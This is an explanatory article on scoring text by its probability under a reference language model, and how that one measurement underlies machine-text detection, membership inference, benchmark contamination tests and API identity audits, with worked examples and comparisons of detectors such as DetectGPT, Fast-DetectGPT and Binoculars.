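# Scoring text under a reference model: one measurement behind four kinds of AI audit

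## What does it mean to score a text under a reference model?

Scoring a text under a language model means computing the probability that the model assigns to an existing text. Researchers have built several kinds of AI audit on this measurement. An audit is a check on an AI system or its output by someone who does not want to rely on the developer's claims. The auditor needs a language model that they trust and can run, called the *reference model*. If they are examining a particular system, that system is the *target model*. The *scoring model* is whichever of the two computes the probabilities in a given test.

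Auditors use this measurement to try to answer four questions. In machine-text detection, they ask whether a language model or a person wrote a text. In membership inference, they ask whether a text was in the target model's training data (a *member*) or not (a *non-member*). In contamination testing, they ask whether the training data included the questions or answers of a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do. In identity testing, they ask whether the model behind an API, the interface through which a company sells access to a model on its own machines, is the one the company names.

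Money and reputations depend on the answers. Sun and Cai (2026), in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of a publisher who suspects that a developer trained on its articles, and cite the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. On contamination, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 questions, is on the web, so the training data of models that use web text may well include some of it. If so, the benchmark result overstates what the model can do.

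### From tokens to a score

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

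To generate text, a program draws one of these words, adds it to the end and repeats. To score a text, the auditor feeds in the finished text and reads off the model's probability for the actual token at each position. Each probability is based on the tokens that precede it in the text, not on tokens the model generated. Training works the same way, where it is called "teacher forcing". Because the whole text is available from the start, the network can process every position in a single forward pass (one run from input to output), while generation needs a new step for each token.

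Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole text:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, so people work with logarithms, here natural ones. The *log-likelihood* is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. The *surprisal* of one token is minus the logarithm of its probability. In the toy example, it is 0.82 for "all" and 2.53 for "that". *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 4 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

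Two other quantities, entropy and log-rank, describe the position as well as the token. *Entropy* is the average surprisal of all the tokens that could come next, weighted by the model's probabilities. After "So long and thanks for", entropy is 1.21, so "all" is less surprising than average and "that" is much more surprising. *Log-rank* is the logarithm of a token's rank when the vocabulary is ordered from most to least probable. "All" ranks first and "that" ranks fourth, so their log-ranks are 0 and 1.39. Log-rank preserves the order of the candidates but not the differences between their probabilities. For a whole text, auditors usually average both quantities over the tokens.

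### A worked example

Take a text of four tokens and two models, A and B.

| Token | Probability under A | Surprisal under A | Probability under B | Surprisal under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Whole text | 0.004 | 5.52 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The log-likelihoods are −5.52 for A and −6.91 for B. Dividing each total surprisal by four and taking the exponential gives perplexities of about 3.98 for A and 5.62 for B. The *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, is 0.004 / 0.001 = 4. If A and B were the only possible authors, the text would be four-to-one evidence for A.

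All of that evidence comes from tokens 2 and 3, which are each twice as probable under A. Tokens 1 and 4 are equally probable under both models. If the text were ten times as long with the same pattern, the perplexities would stay the same, but the likelihood ratio would be 4 to the tenth power, or about a million. Because small differences per token add up, a page of text can distinguish between the models even when a single sentence is too short to do so.

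An auditor can compare scores only if they were computed in the same way. A model can take in a limited number of tokens at once (1,024 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model), so the auditor has to split a longer text into pieces, and the tokens at the start of each piece have little context before them. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a widely used Hugging Face software library, reports how much the splitting method matters for the large version of GPT-2 on a standard test text. The model's perplexity is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate pieces, and 16.44 when the pieces overlap so that nearly every token has at least 512 tokens of context. An auditor who scored one model the first way and a rival the second way would therefore find a gap caused by the method, even if the two models predicted the text equally well.

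Tokenizers cause a similar problem. Perplexity is an average per token, so if one model's tokenizer cuts a text into 100 tokens and another's cuts it into 130, the two averages are over different units. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend comparing perplexities only between models with the same tokenizer.

### Why a single score means little

Suppose the auditor also scores a four-token cliché, and that both A and B give it a probability of 0.2. Under A, the cliché is fifty times as probable as the text in the table, but the ratio between the two models is 1, so the auditor learns nothing about A from the high score. Clichés, licence notices, famous quotations and the set phrases of legal writing are probable under every competent model. Sun and Cai list other factors that affect token probabilities but are unrelated to the audit: rare words, topic, writing style, document length and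 how well calibrated the model is.

How much this matters in practice depends on the kind of text. Detection is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case (here a text with machine involvement) scores above a random negative one (a human text). Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six language models continue, fill in, rewrite or recreate 5,000 Chinese texts by human writers, then tested plain log-likelihood as a detector. Its AUROC was 0.891 on legal texts but only 0.575 on literature. Each figure compares texts within one genre. Using the same cut-off for both genres would add a further difficulty, because they start from different levels of predictability.

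An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to be lower for the texts it should flag, so its sign can be reversed. In the part of the benchmark where models continued a human opening, entropy had an AUROC of 0.317 because the machine texts usually had lower entropy, and reversing the sign would give 0.683. AUROC also averages over every possible cut-off, including ones nobody would use. A teacher cares about the *false-positive rate*, the share of innocent cases that a test flags, and the test's *power*, the probability that it flags a case it should flag. On the same continuations, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.743, but its accuracy was only 58.5% with the cut-off set to flag 1% of human texts.

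The remedy is to compare the score with a second quantity. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, write out thirteen methods from detection and membership inference as formulas, and nearly all of them make such a comparison. The second quantity may be the text's score under another model, its size after ordinary file compression, the scores of slightly altered versions, or the surprisal expected from the model's own probabilities. Each is a guess at how probable the text would have been anyway. Koike and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the best possible comparison for both detection and membership inference is the same likelihood ratio.

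### Three roles for the trusted model

All four audits use the same arithmetic, but the trusted model represents something different in each, so a result that makes sense under one interpretation can be worthless under another.

**A stand-in for an unknown generator.** A teacher with a suspicious essay does not know which model might have written it, and usually could not run that model anyway. So the teacher scores the essay under another model, hoping that language models resemble one another more than they resemble people. Generation favours probable tokens, and operators commonly strengthen this effect by lowering a setting called temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely word from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers that of the least likely from 0.08 to 0.02. Text from one model therefore tends to be predictable under another, but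 the substitution can still fail. In *C-ReD*, Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on Chinese texts from nine models that they could reach only through APIs, and attributed some of the weak results to a mismatch between the fixed reference model and the real generator.

**A baseline for predictability.** In membership and contamination tests, the main score comes from the target model, because the question is what that model trained on. The reference model's score is used only to correct for how predictable the text is. In the worked example, let A be the target and B the reference. A's 0.004 could mean that A trained on the text, or only that the text is easy to predict. B's 0.001 estimates how easy it is, and the remaining factor of 4 is the part that might be due to training. From B's score alone, the auditor would learn how ordinary the text is but nothing about A's training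 data.

The ideal baseline would be the text's probability among all human writing. Nobody can compute that, so auditors use a second model's probability instead, or, in some methods, file compression or a table of word frequencies. A reference model trained on the same text would be a poor choice, because its probability for the text would rise along with the target's and cancel the signal the auditor is looking for.

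The reference model can be the very model that a company claims to serve through its API. If that model's weights (the numbers that training produced) are public, the auditor can run a genuine copy and score text under it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that collects one response per prompt from the API and many from the auditor's copy, scores them all under that copy, and checks where the API's response ranks among the others. If the provider is honest, the API's response is another draw from the same model, so it is equally likely to land at any rank.

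An identity test compares two sets of texts under one model, whereas a membership test compares two models on one text. In detection, a high probability is a reason for suspicion. In an identity test, the auditor checks whether responses are typical, so responses that are consistently too probable count against the provider as much as those that are consistently too improbable.

### What access each test needs

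| Audit | What the auditor needs from the system under examination | What the auditor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-text detection | The text alone | A reference model that gives token probabilities |
| Membership and contamination | The target model's token probabilities for a text of the auditor's choosing, or its weights | A reference model or some other baseline |
| Identity | The text of the API's responses | The weights of the claimed model, run with the same settings |

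The middle row is the hardest to satisfy. An auditor who has the target's weights can score any text, but one who has only API access often can't. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that some closed APIs return probabilities for the tokens they generate but not for tokens the user supplies, which a membership test needs. Its workaround was to ask GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of the two answers as the first word of the response, which the paper treats as a weaker check. Other endpoints rejected the request for probabilities or returned nothing usable.

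*Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that APIs that return probabilities typically do so for only the 20 most probable tokens. That is enough for some purposes. Limiting the paper's own data to the top 20 or 40 tokens changed the AUROC of a score based on a model's yes-or-no verdict by less than 0.0001, because "yes" and "no" were almost always near the top. But an arbitrary document may contain rare names and unusual phrases whose tokens rank hundreds of places down, so their probabilities would be missing from the list. Without the full distribution, the auditor also cannot compute exact entropy.

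In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how common this access is on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers. Of the endpoints they could reach, 23% returned log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. When they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log-probability of a given first token varied around its average, because other users' requests in the same batch and differences between machines affect the calculation. A single reading is therefore not enough, so they average over repeated requests.

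Identity tests require less from the provider because they work with ordinary responses, but they need published weights. For a closed model, outsiders have no genuine copy to compare against. They can still compare the API with its own past behaviour, as Chauvin and colleagues do. This can reveal that something changed, but not whether the model was the right one to begin with.

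## Why do different audits lead to the same likelihood ratio?

A machine-text detector tests where a text came from, while a membership test examines how a model was trained. Koike and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, both have the same best score, which is the text's probability under the model divided by its probability among human texts. Half of the proof is a textbook result about hypothesis tests, but the rest depends on an assumption that no real language model meets.

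### The best test between two known hypotheses

The textbook result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose there are exactly two hypotheses, and each specifies the probability of every possible observation. The tester first chooses a maximum false-positive rate. No test within that limit has more power than the one that flags the observations with the highest likelihood ratio.

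The reason is a matter of budgeting. Flagging a text costs false positives in proportion to its probability under the null hypothesis, and it buys power in proportion to its probability under the alternative. To get the most power for a fixed budget, the tester should buy the texts with the best ratio first. Imagine that only four texts are possible. Let Q be the distribution of human text and M the model:

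| Text | P_Q (human) | P_M (model) | P_M / P_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 |
| c | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| d | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

A teacher who allows a false-positive rate of 10% can flag a and b, catching 30% of the machine texts. No other test catches more at that rate. Ranking the texts by P_M alone would put c first, because the model produces it half the time, but people also write c so often that a teacher who flagged it would wrongly accuse 40% of human authors.

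This proves the detection half of the theorem. The null hypothesis is that the text x was drawn from Q, and the alternative is that it was drawn from M, so the best score is P_M(x)/P_Q(x). In practice the teacher knows neither distribution exactly, so the lemma only identifies what a detector should try to approximate and doesn't guarantee that a given approximation is good.

### From training data to the same ratio

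A membership test treats the text x as fixed and the model as random. Under the null hypothesis, the developer trained on N random human-written texts. Under the alternative, the developer trained on N − 1 such texts plus x. The likelihood ratio is the probability of training producing this particular model under the alternative, divided by that probability under the null. Nobody can compute either probability for a network with billions of weights, so Koike and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming a perfect fit.

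Training pushes a language model to give its training texts as much probability as possible. A model with unlimited capacity that did this perfectly would give each text a probability equal to its share of the training set, so a text x that appears K times among the N training texts would have P_M(x) = K/N. Such a model would be a table of frequencies, and it would give probability zero to every text outside the training set.

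Only K matters. Once the auditor knows K, the other N − K places in the training set hold random human texts other than x, whichever hypothesis is true, so their contents are not evidence for either hypothesis.

Now write q for P_Q(x). Under the null hypothesis, each of the N draws has probability q of being x, so K follows a binomial distribution with N trials. Under the alternative, one copy is certain and the other N − 1 draws are random, so K is 1 plus a binomial count with N − 1 trials. Let C(N, k) be the number of ways to choose k places out of N. For any k of at least 1:

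P(K = k, x added) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × q^(k − 1) × (1 − q)^(N − k)

P(K = k, x not added) = C(N, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(N − k)

When we divide the first line by the second, the powers of 1 − q cancel. The powers of q leave 1/q and the two counts leave k/N, so the likelihood ratio is k/(Nq). Since k/N is P_M(x), this is P_M(x)/P_Q(x) again.

In the formula, Nq is the number of copies expected by chance. Suppose a licence notice is expected to appear by chance 1,000 times in the training set and appears 1,001 times. The ratio is 1.001, so there is almost no evidence that anyone added it on purpose, even though the model certainly trained on it. For a long original article, the expected number might be one in a billion, so a single copy gives a ratio of a billion. Membership inference on original writing would therefore be trivial if the model fit its training set perfectly.

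### How far above guessing can a test get?

The theorem also limits how accurate any test can be. If half the texts come from M and half from Q, guessing is right 50% of the time, and a test's *advantage* is its accuracy minus that 50%. The best possible advantage is half the *total variation distance* (TV), which is the largest difference between a set of texts' probability under M and its probability under Q. In the table above, the best set is a, b and c, which has probability 0.8 under M and 0.5 under Q, so the distance is 0.3. A teacher who flags those three texts correctly classifies 80% of machine texts and 50% of human ones, for an accuracy of 65% and an advantage of 0.15.

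Pinsker's inequality limits this distance in terms of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL). Here, that is the average over human texts of log P_Q(x) − log P_M(x), or the extra surprisal from predicting human writing with M instead of with the true distribution:

TV ≤ √(KL/2), so advantage = TV/2 ≤ √(KL/8)

For the four texts, the divergence is 0.265 and the bound is 0.18, a little above the true 0.15.

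The bound is rarely useful on real documents. An advantage cannot exceed 0.5, and the bound reaches 0.5 once the divergence is 2. The divergence is for the whole text, so a difference of 0.02 per token brings it to 2 in 100 tokens. The frequency-table model gives zero probability to human texts outside its training set, which makes the divergence infinite. The assumption behind the membership half of the theorem therefore makes the bound uninformative.

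The bound also may not apply to membership at all. Its derivation compares a text drawn from M with one drawn from Q, but in a membership test members and non-members are both human writing, not draws from M. If M fits its training data perfectly, this makes no difference, because picking a random training text is the same as sampling from the frequency table. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) gives the exact answer for this case. When the possible data points can be listed, as texts can, a learner that preserves the training frequencies leaks the most. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the best advantage against it is half the expected total variation distance between those frequencies and the true distribution.

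The bound can fail for a model that generalises. A model could match the human distribution almost exactly but give each training text 1% too much probability. The training texts are a tiny part of everything people might write, so the divergence is close to zero and the bound allows almost no advantage. But an auditor who knew Q could identify every member, because the ratio would be 1.01 for members and slightly under 1 for everything else. The example is artificial, but it shows that a model's training texts can be identifiable even when its writing is very close to human writing.

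How well an audit can detect membership depends on how strongly any single text influences the trained model. Aubinais and colleagues prove a bound on the advantage using the mutual information I between the model's parameters and one training text, which measures how much the parameters reveal about the text. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the advantage is at most √(I/8). This bound has the same form as the one in the theorem but uses a different quantity, and they warn that it too is typically loose.

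### What changes when the fit is imperfect

Koike and colleagues acknowledge that language models typically make only one pass over their training data, and that other scores may then do better than P_M(x). Their measurements show that real models are far from frequency tables. They tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. On Wikipedia articles, plain log-likelihood separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.512 for the model with 160 million parameters and 0.565 for the one with 12 billion, whereas a frequency table would score close to 1.

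Earlier work had reached a similar ratio without a perfect fit. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, treat training as a random process that favours parameters with a low total loss on the training data. Here too, the auditor needs only one number from the target model, its loss on x, and access to the weights adds nothing. The best test compares that loss with the typical loss on x of models that have not seen it. If the loss is the surprisal of the whole text, and one sets the parameter for the randomness of training to 1, the likelihood ratio for a given set of other training data becomes:

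P_M(x) / (average probability of x under models trained without x)

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, derive a related ratio from Bayes' rule. The denominator is an average over models with the same design and data source, half of them trained with x and half without. Training new models for every x takes a lot of compute, so their lighter version uses only models trained without x and scales the average up. They then check whether the ratio for x is large compared with the ratios for other items from the same population. They stress that the denominator is not the frequency of x in that population.

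That distinction disappears under a perfect fit. If x was not added on purpose, K/N averages out to exactly q over random training sets, so the average prediction of similar models equals the frequency of the text. For real models, the two can differ widely. Suppose every model of a certain size is bad at Latvian. A Latvian article from the training set may be much less probable under M than among human texts, so P_M(x)/P_Q(x) would wrongly suggest that it is a non-member. Comparing M with similar models that were not trained on the article could still show the effect of training. Detection does need Q in the denominator, because the alternative there is that a person wrote the text. For membership, I think the average over similar models is the better denominator, and Q is a stand-in for it.

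The shared numerator also causes confusion between the two tasks. If M generated a text, P_M(x) is likely to be high even if M never trained on it. Before the theorem, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) pointed out in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* that detectors and membership tests rely on much the same likelihood signals. According to Koike and colleagues, Naseh and Mireshghallah also found that membership tests often misclassify machine-generated text as training data.

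### What methods use in place of human text

Because P_Q is unavailable, every method that follows this formula needs a substitute for it. Koike and colleagues divide the substitutes into outside sources of probabilities and altered copies of the text. The table lists some of the methods they analyse.

| Method | Built for | Score, apart from its sign | Substitute for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Membership | log P_M(x) − log P_ref(x) | A second language model |
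| Zlib | Membership | log P_M(x) / compressed size | A file compressor |
| DC-PDD | Membership | Cross-entropy between the model's token probabilities and corpus frequencies | Token frequencies in a web corpus |
| Binoculars | Detection | log P_M(x) / expected log-probability under a second model | Entropy across two models |
| Neighborhood | Membership | Average of log P_M(x) − log P_M(altered copy) | Altered copies, scored under M |
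| DetectGPT | Detection | Average of log P_M(x) − log P_M(altered copy) | Altered copies, scored under M |

A second language model is the most direct substitute, but how good a substitute it is depends on its training data. In their membership experiments, Koike and colleagues used the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, as the reference for the larger ones. Its training data, the Pile, also included the members. The comparison can work only to the extent that a small model retains less of each text than a large one.

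A compressor or a frequency table avoids this problem but is a much cruder model of what people write. Zlib finds repeated strings, and token frequencies ignore word order. The Zlib score also departs from the theorem because it divides one log-scale quantity by another, whereas the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. Like perplexity, the Zlib score does not grow with the length of the text, which makes it easier to use one cut-off for texts of different lengths but discards the extra evidence in a longer text.

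Zlib also shows that a substitute can suit membership inference but not the detection of machine text. Members and non-members are both human writing and compress about equally well. Machine text has lower surprisal than human text but also compresses better, so the ratio of surprisal to compressed size differs little between the two.

Comparing a text with altered copies of itself requires no outside estimate of Q. DetectGPT and Neighborhood use another model to replace part of the text, with a masking rate of 30% in these experiments, and score the altered copies under M. A large drop in probability suggests that M favours the exact wording, perhaps because it generated or memorised the text. Koike and colleagues justify the method as a way of averaging over paraphrases. Averaging improves the estimate of Q if paraphrases differ more in probability under M than they do in human writing.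 The theorem does not show whether they do, so this has to be tested empirically.

Some methods do not fit the classification neatly. DC-PDD is listed both with the methods that use an outside reference and with those that fall outside the framework because they compute a single quantity instead of a ratio. Another membership score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens and has no baseline. The theorem also concerns only the ideal score. Koike and colleagues note that it does not imply that a method that does well at one task will do well at the other, and they test this separately.

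### Benchmarks and APIs

Contamination testing is membership inference on a set of items. The framework of Sablayrolles and colleagues extends to this case because it has a separate in-or-out variable for each item. To test whether M was trained on the whole benchmark or none of it, the auditor would divide the joint probability of all the questions under M by their average joint probability under models that were not trained on them.

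Pooling questions can turn very weak evidence into strong evidence. If 1,000 questions each give a likelihood ratio of 1.01, and the questions are independent, the combined ratio is about 21,000. Errors accumulate in the same way. A baseline that is 1% too low on every question produces the same 21,000 with no contamination. The questions also aren't really independent, because a model that is good at biology will assign higher probability to all the biology questions. The average in the denominator therefore has to be over the whole set, not over each question separately. The alternative hypothesis is also less definite than for a single text, because a developer may have trained on only some of the questions, and each possible subset has its own likelihood ratio.

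The null hypothesis of an identity test is that the API serves the published model with the stated settings, so the auditor can compute the probability of any response under it. Zhu and colleagues define the alternative much more broadly, as any observable deviation, including fine-tuning, hidden prompts, complete replacement and quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision). For any one specific deviation, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a best test. To detect a particular quantised version, the auditor would divide a response's probability under that version by its probability under the genuine model. Detecting a fine-tuned version would require a different ratio, and a response that counts as evidence for one substitution may count against the other. Because no single ratio is best for every deviation, the auditor can only test fit, meaning whether the responses look like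 draws from the claimed model in some chosen respect.

The choice of what to compare determines which differences a test can find. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of responses with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two responses are. One kernel counts only exact matches. With enough data it would detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no identical responses. A second kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. It can miss some differences completely, yet with an average of ten samples per prompt it had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, including plain log-likelihood, and picked log-rank because it best separated the genuine model from altered versions.

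Every test of fit has this limitation. In *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, Janssen (2000) proves that any such test has high power against only a limited number of kinds of departure from the null hypothesis. For example, suppose the false-positive rate is 5% and each departure is just large enough that a test designed for it would detect it 64% of the time. Janssen's inequality implies that no single test can reach 55% power against more than ten such departures if they are mutually orthogonal (roughly, unrelated). The result applies to the rank test of Zhu and colleagues, which tests fit to the uniform distribution. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which departures a test favours before they choose it. For an API audit, that means deciding in advance which substitutions matter most.

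## How does scoring tell machine-written text from human text?

A perfect detector would divide a text's probability under the model that wrote it by its probability among human texts. A teacher who suspects that a model wrote an essay can't compute either probability, so detectors replace one or both with values computed using an open model. They differ mainly in how they estimate the text's predictability if a model hadn't written it.

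### Likelihood and rank

The oldest scores use one open model as a stand-in for the generator and make no estimate of the human side. For a text of N tokens:

Log-likelihood score = (1/N) × Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Log-rank score = (1/N) × Σ log r(x_t | x_<t)

x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, p is the token's probability, r is its rank, and Σ sums over all positions. In 2019 Sebastian Gehrmann, Hendrik Strobelt and Alexander Rush released GLTR, a tool that shows the probability and rank of every token. In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) credit GLTR with showing that machine-written text tends to use probable, highly ranked tokens.

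Rank fixes one fault of likelihood, which is that a program can pick the top candidate every time and still get very different scores. The top candidate may have a probability of 0.9 in the middle of a set phrase and 0.1 at the start of a sentence, which gives surprisals of 0.11 and 2.30, but its log-rank is 0 in both places. An unusual subject still makes words rank lower throughout a text, whoever wrote it, so neither score has a cut-off that suits every genre.

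### DetectGPT and its altered copies

DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, compares a text x with its altered copies x′, all scored under p:

DetectGPT score = (log p(x) − mean of log p(x′)) / standard deviation of log p(x′)

A recipe and its altered copies all contain the stock phrases of recipes, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of genre. The division puts the difference on a common scale. A drop of 5 is strong evidence if the copies' scores differ from one another by about 1, and weak evidence if they differ by 10. The method assumes that machine-written text sits near a local peak of the generator's probability, so that almost any change makes it less probable, and that human text does not sit near such a peak. The drawback is the computation needed to generate and score each copy.

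### Fast-DetectGPT on one token

Fast-DetectGPT, from 2024, gets rid of the copies. It keeps the original text as context and asks which other tokens the model might have produced at each position. The model's output already contains the probability of every alternative, so a program can calculate the average and the spread exactly. If s_t is the surprisal of the actual token, H_t the entropy at that position and σ_t the standard deviation of the surprisal there:

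Fast-DetectGPT score = Σ (H_t − s_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

Suppose the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.802, and the standard deviation is 0.703. If the text contains the first candidate, its score is (0.802 − 0.357) / 0.703, or about +0.63.

| Token in the text | Probability | Surprisal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.7 | 0.357 | +0.63 |
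| Second candidate | 0.2 | 1.609 | −1.15 |
| Third candidate | 0.1 | 2.303 | −2.13 |

One token is weak evidence, but over 100 positions like this one, the numerator grows a hundredfold and the denominator only tenfold, so the score grows tenfold. A program that always chose the top candidate would score +6.3. One that sampled at a temperature of 0.5 would average about +4.5, and a person who chose the three candidates 50%, 30% and 20% of the time would average about −4.5.

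A program that sampled from the model's probabilities without sharpening them would score exactly 0 on average, so 0 is not a natural dividing line between human and machine text. The score separates the two because people choose improbable tokens more often than the model's probabilities imply, and it separates them better when the operator has lowered the temperature.

### Binoculars and the missing prompt

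Binoculars, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues also published in 2024, uses two related models with the same tokenizer, an "observer" and a "performer". In the version that Cui and colleagues take from the released code, the score is:

Binoculars score = log perplexity under the performer / log cross-perplexity

The numerator is the performer's average surprisal at the actual tokens. The denominator is the average surprisal the performer would have if the observer had chosen the tokens instead. If the performer's probabilities at the position in the table are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the observer's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the denominator at that position is the cross-entropy 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.927. The ratio is then 0.38 if the actual token is the first candidate and 1.74 if it is the second. Over a whole text, a low ratio means that the tokens were easier to predict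 than another language model's choices would have been, which suggests that a machine wrote the text. When Cui and colleagues set the cut-off to flag 0.1% of human texts, it was near 0.80.

The score needs a denominator because chatbots write in answer to prompts, and the auditor sees only the answer. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) describes what the makers of Binoculars call the "capybara problem", in which an odd prompt leads a model to write high-perplexity text that detectors based on raw perplexity miss. Suppose someone asks for a story about a capybara who works as a notary. The story is predictable given the prompt, but without it the average surprisal might be 2.4, the same as for an ordinary human story. The strange subject also makes the two models' predictions less certain, so the cross-entropy might be 3.0, compared with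 2.4 for the human story. The ratios are then 0.8 for the capybara story and 1.0 for the human one, so the detector can separate them.

The correction is partial because it works only to the extent that the hidden prompt makes the models' predictions more spread out. If the prompt supplied a surname or a measurement that the models would confidently guess wrong, the numerator rises but the denominator doesn't.

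Fast-DetectGPT can also use two models, and its H_t then becomes the same cross-entropy. The remaining difference is that Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the expected surprisal and divides the result by the standard deviation, while Binoculars divides by the expected surprisal.

### Likelihood methods since Binoculars

The implicit reward model, or IRM, compares a chatbot with the model it was made from. Developers first train a base model to predict text, most of it human, and then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, score a text by

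IRM score = log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

The name IRM comes from a theoretical result that, if this kind of tuning fully succeeded, the ratio of the two probabilities would show how highly the tuning process rewarded the text. A simpler explanation of why IRM might work is that the base model stands in for human writing and the tuned model for chatbots in general, so their ratio directly imitates the ideal likelihood ratio. Not every pair of models works. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) subtracted a smaller model's log-likelihood from a larger one's and reported an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, on ChatGPT's answers.

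EchoPrompt, described in *Once a Response, Always a Response* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), replaces the missing prompt with a fixed passage stating that what follows is an AI assistant's response to a user. It takes the tuned model's log-likelihood for the text with this passage in front and subtracts the base model's log-likelihood for the text without it. To check that the passage itself matters, the researchers added it within single base models from four families, and in each one it raised the probability of machine text more than that of human text. With the Llama-3-8B pair and a false-positive rate of 1%, EchoPrompt detected 81.9% of machine texts on average across their benchmarks, compared with 73.1% for IRM. The gap in average AUROC was much smaller, 0.956 against 0.949, so the improvement is concentrated at the low false-positive rates a teacher would need.

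Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, keep existing scores but change how a detector combines them. They found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores vary widely at the start of a text, where the model has little context. Their method, a Markov random field, labels each token as human or machine and adds a penalty whenever two neighbours get different labels, with less weight on the early positions. It learns a 2 × 2 set of parameters and can be added to DetectGPT or Fast-DetectGPT. They report gains on three datasets, including tests on generators not used in calibration.

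Like DetectGPT, *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) compares a text's score before and after altering it, but the alteration is cruder. It shuffles the sentences of each paragraph, or the words if there is only one sentence, and measures the change in perplexity. La Cava and Tagarelli expect machine text to lose more coherence, because a model that writes one token at a time has no plan for the whole. The detector fits separate curves to human and machine texts in each genre, so it needs labelled examples even though it trains no network. La Cava and Tagarelli report false-positive rates up to 17 times lower than those of earlier methods. Cui and colleagues' adapted version did much worse. With the cut-off set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flagged 26 of 7,521 new human texts, more than three times the intended rate, and caught 12% of a set of machine texts, most of which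 had been edited to evade detection.

### Which stand-in should an auditor use?

The weights of most popular chatbots are secret, so the choice of stand-in matters for all these methods. According to *SPADE* (2026), the original Fast-DetectGPT paper used GPT-J-6B to supply the alternatives and GPT-Neo-2.7B to score them, but the project's code page now recommends Llama-3-8B with its tuned version.

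A newer or larger model is not reliably better. When Cui and colleagues replaced the Falcon-7B pair in Binoculars with the much more recent Gemma-4-12B pair and recalibrated the cut-off, the detector almost stopped working. *READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared two stand-ins on 9,600 texts, half of them human-written, and Liu and colleagues did the same on DetectRL, a benchmark with texts from four generators.

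| Detector and measure | Better stand-in | Worse stand-in | Test by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, share caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Falcon-7B: 41.3% | Gemma-4-12B: 0.7% | Cui and colleagues |
| Fast-DetectGPT, share caught at the same setting | Falcon-7B: 60.3% | Gemma-4-12B: 0.2% | Cui and colleagues |
| Binoculars, accuracy | Gemma-2-9B: 72.0% | Qwen2.5-1.5B: 61.0% | Su and colleagues |
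| Binoculars, AUROC | Llama-3.2-1B: 0.921 | Gemma-2-2B: 0.804 | Liu and colleagues |
| IRM, AUROC | Llama-3.2-1B: 0.972 | Gemma-2-2B: 0.866 | Liu and colleagues |

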